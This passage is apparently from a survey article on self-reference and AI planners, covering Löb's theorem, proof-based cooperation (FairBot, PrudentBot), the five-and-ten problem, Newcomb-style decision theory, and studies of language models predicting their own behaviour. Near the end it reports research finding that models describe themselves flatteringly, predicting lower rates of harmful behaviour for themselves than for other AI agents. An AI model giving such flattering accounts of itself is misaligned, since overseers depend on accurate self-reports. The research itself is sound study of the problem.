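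*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) drops exact verification in favor of a construction that requires only that an agent approximately trust its successor over a limited number of steps.

### Cooperation by proof

With same-choice copies, Löb's theorem is a help. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that read each other's code and look for proofs about each other. The simplest is FairBot:

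```
fairbot(other):
    if Peano arithmetic proves that other(fairbot) cooperates:
        cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, without ever running the opponent. When two FairBots meet, two outcomes look consistent. Both may find a proof and cooperate, or neither may find one and both defect.

Löb's theorem settles which it is. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The code guarantees □A → B and □B → A. If Peano arithmetic proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, and then both programs cooperate. Therefore

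□(A and B) → (A and B).

Peano arithmetic can derive from the code that if "A and B" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B", so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first found this result.

The assumption □φ → φ was unjustified for an agent judging its later self, but here the code guarantees it, because the program cooperates if it finds a proof of cooperation. The result depends on which action requires a proof. If a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, two copies of it will both defect. This follows from the same theorem, because the code guarantees □D → D, where D is the statement that both copies defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives further cases in which the outcome is the opposite of what one might expect.

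FairBot can cooperate with an opponent whose code differs from its own. Two versions written in different programming languages cooperate, and they can even use different proof systems if those systems have enough in common. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would score more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with a program that always cooperates. The proof about defection requires a system stronger than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because there is no proof that the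 program cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists without assuming its own consistency.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

### Searching only short proofs

FairBot as written cannot be run, because it would have to search infinitely many proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a version that searches all proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds no proof that the other agent cooperates. Two copies of this version cooperate when k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and every one of them at first either answered that both would defect or reached the right answer by an invalid argument.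 Defection seems obvious because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, so it seems that both searches should reach the limit without finding one.

The copies cooperate once k is large enough. Löb's argument provides a proof whose length barely depends on k, so they don't have to follow the regress. Suppose a proof that covers all large k takes N characters. Adapting it to one particular k gives a proof of about 2N characters plus the digits of k. If N were a million, a limit of k = 4 million would be more than enough, because the proof would take about two million characters plus the 22 binary digits of k. Critch doesn't calculate how large k must be in practice.

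The argument also needs a proof system that can verify its own proofs without making them much longer. Critch's later work assumed that the length grows at most linearly. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a polynomial bound instead and shows that this weaker bound is enough.

Critch extends the result to differently written programs. Any two programs cooperate if each always cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, as long as their limits on proof length are large enough and allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

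No computer could try every string as a possible proof, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of just 100 characters. A practical program would have to look for Löb's argument directly, or accept a proof from an untrusted source, as the agent with the suggester does.

### Proofs and the two roads

In the two-roads game, a proof search ends, but it doesn't get the copies to take different roads. Suppose the program goes right if it can prove that its copy goes left, and otherwise goes left. Let L be the statement that the copy goes left. Since both copies run the same code, L is true exactly when T does not prove L. If T proved L, it would also prove □L, the statement that L is provable in T, and from that it would prove that the copy goes right, contradicting L. A consistent T therefore has no proof of L, so both copies go left and score 0. L is a version of the sentence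 Gödel used to show that some true statements have no proof.

Proofs do better in the earlier game, where each copy scores 5 if they meet on the right and 1 if they meet on the left. Suppose the program goes right if it can prove that its copy goes right, and otherwise goes left. By Löb's theorem, both copies go right and score 5, whereas planners with a depth counter could get stuck meeting on the left and score 1.

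The designer has still chosen the outcome by choosing the rule. Under the mirror-image rule, a program goes left if it proves that the other goes left, and otherwise goes right. Two copies with this rule meet on the left and score 1. If a program with one rule meets a program with the other, each would need to prove that its opponent's search fails. Neither can, so both take their fallback roads and miss each other. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't resolve games with several outcomes of this kind.

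### When a prover meets a simulator

FairBot also cooperates with the ε-grounded program, which usually simulates its opponent and copies its action. Oesterheld proves this in his 2022 note with another use of Löb's theorem. Let G be the statement that the grounded program cooperates with FairBot. If G has a proof, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the grounded program does too, whether or not it simulates. So □G → G holds, and by Löb's theorem G has a proof.

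PrudentBot needs a small change because the grounded program fails its second test by cooperating with probability ε even with a constant defector. Oesterheld relaxes the test to require defection with a probability of at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.95 for ε = 0.05. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and the grounded program cooperates only 5% of the time.

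Critch and colleagues proposed another program, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. When the opponent is the grounded program, the proof doesn't require Löb's theorem, because the grounded program's code makes the implication true. (Proofs about one's own actions carry a separate risk, since any statement of the form "if I do this, then..." is true when the program doesn't do it.) Oesterheld concludes that all these programs cooperate with each other, for suitable ε and θ. Designers therefore don't have to agree whether to use proofs or simulation. The older program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is still incompatible with all of them.

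### How much can be proved about a learned program?

Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is artificial because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly very long computations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept.

A more serious objection is that the behavior of a large learned program may have no short proof. A record of a deterministic program's run on one input proves what the program does on that input, but this proof is at least as long as the run, so it saves nothing over simulation. A shorter proof has to exploit some regularity in the code. FairBot has one by design, a single line that makes it cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A neural network's choices depend on billions of numbers set by training, and they may not follow a rule simple enough to state and prove. Even "this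 action is safe" may have no definition precise enough for a proof.

No method can correctly judge every modification of an agent. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows this by extending the reasoning behind Rice's theorem from single programs to the relation between an agent and a proposed modification of it. A designer can still accept only those modifications that come with a valid proof.

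Amin (2026) builds a system on this principle in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. A person, a search program or a language model may propose a change to an interpreter, the program that runs other programs, but must attach a proof that the change preserves existing behaviour. A small trusted checker then accepts or rejects the change. In one example, the checker accepts a change that lets a number act as multiplication, so that `(2 3 4)` evaluates to 24 while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only if a checker one level up approves.

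If a later self uses a language model only to make suggestions, and a checker decides which ones to accept, a planner can rely on that later self without proving anything about the model. Löb's theorem still limits how far the planner can trust the checker. If the inner copy is a learned network that chooses its actions directly, there is no checker to reason about, and the planner has to predict the network itself.

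## Choosing an action when you can predict your own choice

However a planner predicts itself, it still has to choose an action by comparing what would follow from each one, including those it will not take. This becomes difficult when the planner already knows what it will do.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write this problem as two programs with access to each other's code. The world program pays the agent whatever it takes. The agent program searches for proofs about its options:

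```
agent():
    for a long but limited time, look for a proof that
        taking the 5 gives x and taking the 10 gives y,
        for some x greater than y
    if the search succeeds: take the 5
    otherwise: take the 10
```

The search looks bound to fail, because the 5 is worth less. Yet if it runs for long enough, the agent takes the 5. Let F be the statement "If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0." The agent can prove F as follows:

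1. If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5. (This follows from the world's code.)
2. If the agent takes the 5, then the statement "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" is true. (The agent takes only one bill, and logic counts an if-statement with a false condition as true.)
3. If F has a proof, the agent takes the 5. (This follows from the agent's code, with x = 5 and y = 0.)
4. If F has a proof, F is true. (This combines lines 1 to 3.)
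5. F is true. (This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.)
6. The agent takes the 5. (This follows from lines 3 and 5.)

Strictly, line 3 holds only for proofs short enough for the search to find, so the argument needs the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

F is true. The agent never takes the 10, so nothing it observes later will contradict the claim that the 10 would have yielded 0. Demski and Garrabrant call the argument a spurious proof, and note that thinking longer doesn't free the agent from it.

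*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* reduces the fault to a simpler rule. The agent in effect takes the 5 if it can prove that it will, because taking the 5 is enough to make F true. A proof that you will do something is no reason to do it, but by Löb's theorem the agent finds such a proof and takes the 5.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to line 3 because an agent that acts on the first comparison it proves, in either direction, can't be sure that a proof of F would determine its choice. It might first find a proof that favours the 10. This is true of such an agent, but the program above ends its search early only if it finds a proof that favours the 5. When a reader asked why the argument favours the 5, abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Decision Theory*, likewise pointed to the order in which the agent's code checks for proofs. An agent that acts on either kind of proof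 takes the 10 if it finds the honest proof first, as it would in this simple world. In a world whose code is harder to analyse, the spurious proof may come first, because the honest proof gets longer and the spurious one hardly does.

### Blocking the spurious proof

Under one remedy, the chicken rule, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action before it compares payoffs, and if it finds one, it takes that action. The agent can prove from the world's code that taking the 10 brings 10. If it could also prove that taking the 10 brings 0, the two proofs together would show that it doesn't take the 10. The rule would then make it take the 10, so its proof system would have proved something false. Therefore, a system that proves only true statements cannot prove that taking the 10 brings 0.

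The search for these proofs has to be thorough. abramdemski and Garrabrant point out that a haphazard search might miss "I take the 5" but find "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and use that to complete the faulty argument. They also describe an agent that takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If this agent proved that taking the 5 brings 1,000, it would take the 5 and get only 5, making the proved statement false, so a sound system can't contain such a proof. The rule works here but goes wrong on other problems.

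The difficulty can return when an agent has a copy. Suppose two copies each choose a bill, either the 5 or the 10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Each ignores proofs about its own action and takes the 5 if its remaining proofs conflict, but it can still prove things about the other copy. If it proves that the other takes the 5, it can conclude that taking the 10 would bring 0. It can also prove that the copies always match, so taking the 10 would bring 10. This conflict makes both copies take the 5. A proof that they take the 5 would therefore make its own conclusion true, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

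Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the problem. The probability of getting 10 given that you take the 10 is

P(take the 10 and get 10) / P(take the 10),

which is 0/0 if you are certain to take the 5. A little uncertainty makes the fraction defined without making it sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because in the cases it considers it would be malfunctioning. If that is its only reason for going left, it knows nothing about the right-hand path itself.

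### Rules that act on a self-prediction

Garrabrant has devised several small programs that use predictions of their own output. The predictions come from a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a deterministic program will output, before anyone has worked out whether they are true. The inductor works like a market in which simple programs trade bets on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. No trader that runs quickly can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

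The first program makes a fresh choice every day by predicting itself and doing the opposite:

```
if P(I go left) < 1/2: go left
otherwise: go right
```

The program's predicted probability of going left tends to 1/2. If the market kept pricing left at 0.6, the program would go right each time, and a trader could keep paying 0.4 for bets on right that pay 1. If the market kept pricing left at 0.4, the program would go left each time, and the trader could profit in the same way from bets on left. The program may still go left many days in a row, but the overall fraction of days on which it goes left comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 infinitely often.

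If the threshold is p instead of 1/2, the program goes left with probability p by its own inductor's estimate. Setting p = 0.55 gives the fixed-point probability for the two-roads game with a bonus for left, without a coin or a reflective oracle. But the program is deterministic, so two copies with the same inductor still take the same road every day.

The next program tries to win:

```
if P(I win, given that I go left) > P(I win, given that I go right): go left
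otherwise: go right
```

In Garrabrant's example, left always wins and right wins half the time. The program may still go right forever if a trader with most of the market's money bets heavily that going left would lose. The market cancels that bet whenever the program goes right, so the trader never has to pay, the estimate for left stays near 0, and the program keeps going right. The agent that never learned it could swim off its island was stuck in the same way.

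Exploration solves this problem. The program now goes left whenever it predicts left with a probability below ε, goes right whenever it predicts right with a probability below ε, and otherwise takes the road with the better chance of winning. The trader's bets against left are settled repeatedly, and the trader loses until it runs out of money. The program eventually goes left with probability 1 − ε. At ε = 0.05 it wins 97.5% of the time, because half of its rare trips to the right also win.

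Garrabrant's last program keeps the exploration but never compares the two roads. It asks which road it probably took, given that it won, and copies those odds. If it goes left with probability p, the answer is

P(left, given a win) = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

This doubles the odds of going left rather than right. Suppose, for illustration, that each round's odds come from applying this formula to the previous round's odds. If the odds start at 1 to 19 (p = 0.05), they become 2 to 19, then 4 to 19, and reach 32 to 19 after five rounds, which makes left more likely than right. The program ends at p = 1 − ε, like the program that compares roads. Without exploration, it could also stay at p = 0, because if it never goes left, there are no cases in which it went left and won.

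### Why exploration cannot simply fade away

With ε fixed at 0.05, the program permanently loses 2.5% of its wins. Exploring less over time can reduce this loss, but *density zero exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, explains that the schedule must be chosen carefully.

Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/2^n on day n. Over all time, it then explores only once on average, so a rich enough trader can survive the loss and keep the better road looking bad forever.

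If the agent explores with probability 1/n on day n, it can expect about 14 explorations in the first million days, and the expected total grows without limit. A trader that bets against left every day eventually goes broke. But it can instead bet only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when the expected number of explorations is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 1. If those are the days when the choice matters most, the agent chooses wrongly on all the important ones.

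The schedule therefore has to cover every set of days that a fast program can pick out. Each such set X gets a positive weight w(X), and the weights add up to 1. On the k-th day in X, the agent explores with probability at least w(X)/k. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, the expected number of explorations in every infinite set is unlimited, yet the daily probability of exploring still tends to zero.

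The agent will eventually try every action, so the loss from exploration becomes negligible in the long run only if no mistake does permanent damage.

### Does the choice carry over to the copy?

In the five-and-ten problem everyone agrees on the right answer. With copies, people disagree about what the right answer is. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) gives a concrete prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Sue have each hacked their way onto a list of people who can authorise payments, and each has authorised $1,000,000 to the other. Before the money goes out, a change of policy lets each of them replace that payment with $1,000 to herself. Alice's payoffs are:

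| | Sue leaves her payment | Sue changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves hers | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Alice changes hers | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose Alice and Sue are twins who think alike and know it. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects and holds fixed whatever the action can't influence. Whatever the probability p that Sue leaves her payment, Alice expects $1,000,000 × p from leaving hers and $1,000 more from changing it, so under this theory she should defect.

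Under evidential decision theory, Alice evaluates an action by the payoff she should expect on learning that she has taken it. If r is the probability that Sue chooses as Alice does, leaving is worth $1,000,000 × r and changing is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − r) + $1,000. Leaving is better whenever r is above 0.5005, so Sue's choice only has to match Alice's slightly more often than chance. Meulemans and colleagues design agents that reason this way.

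The best argument for the causal theory is that Alice's choice cannot affect Sue's. A friend who could see what Sue had done would advise Alice to take the extra $1,000 in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the evidential mistake as preferring signs of a good outcome to causes of one. Suppose that a medical condition makes people fond of a certain harmless food. Eating the food is evidence of having the condition, but giving it up would not cure anyone. When critics object that cooperating twins end up richer, causal theorists answer that the situation rewards irrationality.

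That answer is least convincing when the players are exact deterministic copies. Two cells of the table are then impossible, yet the causal calculation still gives them weight. With p = 0.01, it assigns leaving the payment a value of $10,000, although copies that leave their payments always receive $1,000,000. The evidential theory is strongest here because it compares payoffs that the agent could actually receive. A causal theorist can reply that an agent who cooperated would still have done better by defecting. The two sides then disagree about whether it makes sense to hold the copy's action fixed while varying one's own. Ahmed and Elga make a similar argument using cases where deterministic laws settle the choice. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends the causal theory by treating the laws as predictors.

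In Newcomb's problem, a predictor takes the place of the copy. An agent can take either a closed box alone or the box and a visible $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) examines how an agent's decision theory itself affects the prediction. Suppose having evidential rather than causal decision theory raises the chance of a full box by δ. The evidential agent then gains $1,000,000 × δ on average and gives up $1,000, so it does better if δ is above 0.001. If the agent's theory has no effect on the prediction, the causal agent is $1,000 ahead.

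The designer's choice of program causes the actions of every copy of the planner, so even by causal reasoning, a designer whose planner will meet its copies should make it cooperate with them. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that causal theorists can accept that it may be rational for people to cultivate a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem, even if taking one box is irrational when the time comes.

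An agent that follows updateless decision theory always does what it would have committed to before it learned the details of its situation. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 whenever she draws one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, p stays at 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice therefore hides even a low card. The theory requires an earlier self that could foresee every situation, and an agent that keeps thinking of new possibilities never had one.

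### What a learner finds out about its copies

An agent that explores by making random moves gets misleading evidence about whether others' behavior depends on its choices, because nobody can predict a random move. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare random theft may go unpunished because the interviewer could not foresee it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant whose policy was to steal.

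*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* turns this into a version of Newcomb's problem. An agent takes 5 or 10 and also receives a larger reward for being predicted to take the 5, where the predictor knows exactly what the agent knows. Suppose that the reward is 100 times the predicted probability of the 5, and that the agent explores with probability ε = 0.05. An agent that usually takes the 5 gets 5 + 95 = 100. When it explores, it gets 10 + 95 = 105, so the 10 looks better and the agent switches to usually taking it. It then gets 10 + 5 = 15, and only 5 + 5 = 10 when it explores, so it keeps taking the 10. Although the agent judges its actions evidentially, it learns from exploring that they are unconnected to the prediction. For the same reason, it learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it.

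Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly take the one with the highest estimate, in environments where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. Self-driving cars face such an environment. If a trial randomly chooses careful or aggressive driving each day, other drivers can't tell which to expect, and careful driving may look best. But once everyone knows that the cars are always careful, people cut in front of them.

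Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action, given that the learner follows that policy. They prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the policy it converges to must be ratifiable. If some other action were better, the learner's estimates would eventually rank that action higher, and its policy would shift towards it.

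In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds 10 or nothing and the visible prize is 5. If the learner takes one box with probability x, the predictor fills the closed box with probability x. One box is then worth 10x on average and two are worth 10x + 5, so taking two is always better and is the only ratifiable policy. But the average reward of the policy as a whole is

x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,

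which is highest at x = 1. The learner can settle only on the worst policy, which earns 5 instead of 10.

The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it predicted every actual choice with 90% accuracy, including random experiments, taking one box would average 9 and taking both would average 6, and an ordinary learner would discover this. A learner that stops exploring can also settle on one box because it no longer tries taking both.

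When a learner plays against copies that follow its own policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium with themselves. Such a policy defects in the twin prisoner's dilemma and goes left half the time in the two-roads game.

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards vary smoothly with the policy, but a learner may fail to reach it. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits for you there. Only an even split between the cities is ratifiable. A learner that takes the action it currently rates highest, apart from increasingly rare experiments, never splits its choices evenly, so its policy never settles. A softmax learner, which chooses an action more often the higher it rates it, can settle if its preference for the highest-rated action strengthens slowly enough.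 In simulations of a variant in which the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, such learners reliably found that policy. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions and prove that softmax learners never settle in it.

They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each move with the same probability as the learner, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In their runs, the learners kept cycling through the three moves. Settling on an even mix, which is ratifiable, would not have helped much because it averages −3. Always playing rock would always draw and so average 0, but it isn't ratifiable because paper would beat the opponent's rock.

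A learner can avoid these traps by assigning values to whole policies instead of single actions. It then compares always taking one box with always taking two and finds that taking one earns more. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge on the policy that evidential theory ranks highest among those the learners consider. They leave open how practical this is when there are many policies to evaluate.

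### Predicting a decision you are still making

The five-and-ten agent uses a proof of what it will do to settle what to do. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, treats what you will do and what to do as separate questions. Anyone can use evidence to answer whether you will lose a match, but only you can settle whether to lose it, by weighing the reasons for and against losing. Even if you completely believe neuroscientists who tell you that a chip in your brain will make you decide to take a walk at noon, you won't walk intentionally until you decide to.

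Some philosophers in Kant's tradition conclude that prediction and decision belong to different points of view. They hold that you can't regard a choice as certain while you are still making it, because deciding requires an open future. Hieronymi replies that the outcome has to depend on your decision but need not be uncertain. If an inherited condition has a 30% chance of turning fatal and nothing you do affects that chance, the outcome is uncertain but you have nothing to decide. Whether you marry your partner does depend on your decision, even if you are already certain that you will.

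An opponent could say that you are certain only because you have already decided. Hieronymi answers with cases in which the certainty comes from someone else. In one, a close friend tells you that you will adopt a child, and you trust the friend's judgment but don't yet find the reasons convincing. As the reasons begin to convince you, your confidence in the prediction grows, and you don't have to set it aside to decide.

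Hieronymi thinks the difficulty arises when you predict that you will do something other than what you now think best. Professor Procrastinate has good reason to write a review but knows that he will put it off. His best response is to change the prediction, perhaps with a side bet that he would lose by delaying. If he can't do that, he should decline the invitation, just as the sophisticated planner took the detour to avoid temptation. Hieronymi still counts this as a mild defect, because the professor has to plan around his own later decision as if it were someone else's.

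An agent can also use a prediction of its own failure as an excuse. In an example from Stephen White, Pierre expects that he will eventually let slip a friend's secret. In one version, he tells it now to amuse his companions, since it will come out anyway. In another, he tells it now because a later leak would do more damage. Hieronymi accepts the second and rejects the first, although both rest on the same prediction. Pierre's fallback plan should still respect the reasons he would act on if he could rely on himself.

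A planner may also hear a prediction of its choice from a machine that has read its code. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this can give the predictor control. If the planner would go left on hearing "left" and right on hearing "right", either prediction would come true, so the predictor can choose the road by choosing what to announce. If the planner always does the opposite of what it hears, no prediction announced to it can be accurate. The planner's rule for responding determines which announcements can come true. If an agent takes the $10 bill whatever it hears, the only accurate prediction is that it will take the $10 bill.

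## Testing self-prediction in language models

Researchers can test whether a language model predicts its own behavior correctly by asking what it would do in some situation, putting it in that situation in a separate conversation, and comparing its prediction with what it does. A planner built on such a model would depend on these predictions whenever its plan involved its own later decisions or those of a copy.

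### A model predicting itself, and another model predicting it

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested self-prediction in OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In a typical question, the model sees a list of animals and must give the second letter of the animal it would name next. If it would name "lion", the correct prediction is "i". In other questions, it must predict whether a number it would give is even, or which kind of option it would choose in an ethical dilemma. The model must answer without written reasoning, since it could otherwise write "lion" and read off the letter.

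Binder and colleagues found that, before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. They then trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The examples alone might explain this gain. To find out, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour:

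| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predict their own behavior better than the other model does, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples probably wouldn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage at predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

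In another test, after GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, the researchers changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which concerned hypothetical questions. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised its past behaviour would have kept predicting the old behaviour. The result was similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5 and Llama.

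Accuracy falls quickly as the answer gets longer. GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its answer 61.6% of the time, the second 15.1% and the third 8.6%. When asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or the length of a reply, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The training also did not help copies work together. On a test of whether copies can settle on the same choice, GPT-4o's score went from −0.05 to 0, which Binder and colleagues still consider low.

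### The self-simulation conjecture

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Suppose a model is asked for the second letter of its own completion of "Near the summits of Mount". Its earlier layers would work out "Fuji", just as they would for the real prompt, and later layers would extract the "u". This would be a simulation of depth 1 within a single pass through the network.

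The conjecture would explain why later words are so hard to predict, since the network would have to simulate several words in one pass. It also fits the finding that, although the training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, GPT-4o learned roughly how often it would give other answers. GPT-4o's estimates of its first-word probabilities were off by 6.2 percentage points on average, compared with 22.7 for another model trained to predict GPT-4o. Llama's results were less consistent, and its estimates for ethical choices were less accurate than the other model's.

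None of this shows what happens inside the network. To test that directly, researchers could look for "Fuji" in the middle layers while the model answers the hypothetical question. If they replaced it there with "Everest", the predicted letter should change from "u" to "v". They would also need to show that the same parts of the network produce "Fuji" when the model actually completes the sentence. Binder and colleagues tested only whether the models have an advantage in predicting themselves and did not identify the mechanism.

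### Similarity and other explanations

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) attributes apparent self-knowledge to similarity between models. It compares one model's stated judgments about language with another model's probabilities. The more similar two models' probabilities are, the better one model's judgments match the other's probabilities. A model's judgments match its own probabilities no better than this trend predicts. On this account, Llama predicts Llama best only because no other model is as similar to it.

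*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) considers both sets of results and concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict other models. It attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, which doesn't require awareness of its own processing.

Comparing models from outside may not settle the dispute. If Llama predicts its own behaviour by simulating itself, a nearly identical model could predict Llama almost as well by simulating itself. Under both explanations, accuracy should therefore fall as models become less alike. The test with changed behaviour has a similar weakness, because the same weights produce a model's answers and its predictions. Training on Claude's answers might shift both together without any simulation.

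Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation would give a model information that outsiders lack. But they argue that it would not be introspection in a strong sense, because the model would not need to represent anything about its own internal states. A planner only needs to predict its future decisions correctly, which doesn't require introspection in this sense.

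In earlier studies, models had predicted labels that researchers computed from the models' own internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted these labels at least as well, so the models may not have used their internal activity. Binder and colleagues guard against this problem by giving their second model the same questions as the first.

### Newer models and broader questions

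*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested models that had not been trained to predict their own behavior. In one test, a model had to predict which words from a list it would name when asked for associations with a given word. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, models ranked questions by how hard they would find them. Four models that reason at length before answering ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly, while their counterparts that don't reason this way ordered 68.7% correctly.

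In 2026, Blandfort and Pawar, in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four newer models. They also checked whether it helped the models describe their general tendencies, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees. The last column gives the correlation between these descriptions and measured behaviour:

| Model | Accuracy on single answers, before and after | Correlation for tendencies, before and after |
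|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8%, 73.6% | 0.18, 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2%, 70.2% | 0.13, 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9%, 64.7% | 0.03, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2%, 71.4% | 0.02, 0.04 |

Training therefore improves self-prediction in newer models too, but the gain doesn't carry over from predicting single answers to predicting tendencies. These figures don't show whether the newer models predict themselves better than other models could predict them.

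The main part of the study measured the behaviour of models without this training on nine sets of tests. When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Seeing the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", the answers had a correlation of 0.28 with the models' own behaviour. Averaging the other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The models seem to have a rough idea of how AI assistants behave, but little of it is specific to themselves.

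Larger models did not clearly do better. The self-descriptions of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had a correlation only 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that single answers are easier to predict than tendencies because the network computes a single answer in one pass, so training can teach it to report something already there. A tendency exists only across many situations, so no single pass contains it. A planner estimating a tendency by simulation would have to simulate many situations and average the results. Blandfort and Pawar propose comparing predictions made one question at a time with a single prediction for the whole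 set, but have not yet run this test.

Training a model on a record of its behaviour can also change that behaviour, leaving the record out of date. In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar measured how strongly a model's endorsement of a behaviour depends on whether endorsing it means answering "yes" or "no". They trained models to predict this quantity and then measured it again. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour but only 0.85 with its new behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B changed the most, and its predictions correlated better with the new behaviour (0.93) than the old (0.74). Gemma had nearly reached a fixed point, as its behaviour hardly changed and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with both the old and the new.

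*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that what models said about their own sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, matched their behaviour only within the same session. For some other traits, the match held across separate sessions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) adds that training gives models little reliable information for predicting how they would act as agents with tools.

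### Evidence from inside the network

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the computation behind accurate self-reports. They studied learned preferences, which are simpler than the hypothetical answers in Binder and colleagues' tests. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictitious characters, each with random preferences over five features, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. Training used only examples of choices. In separate sessions, they asked the model how much weight each feature carried.

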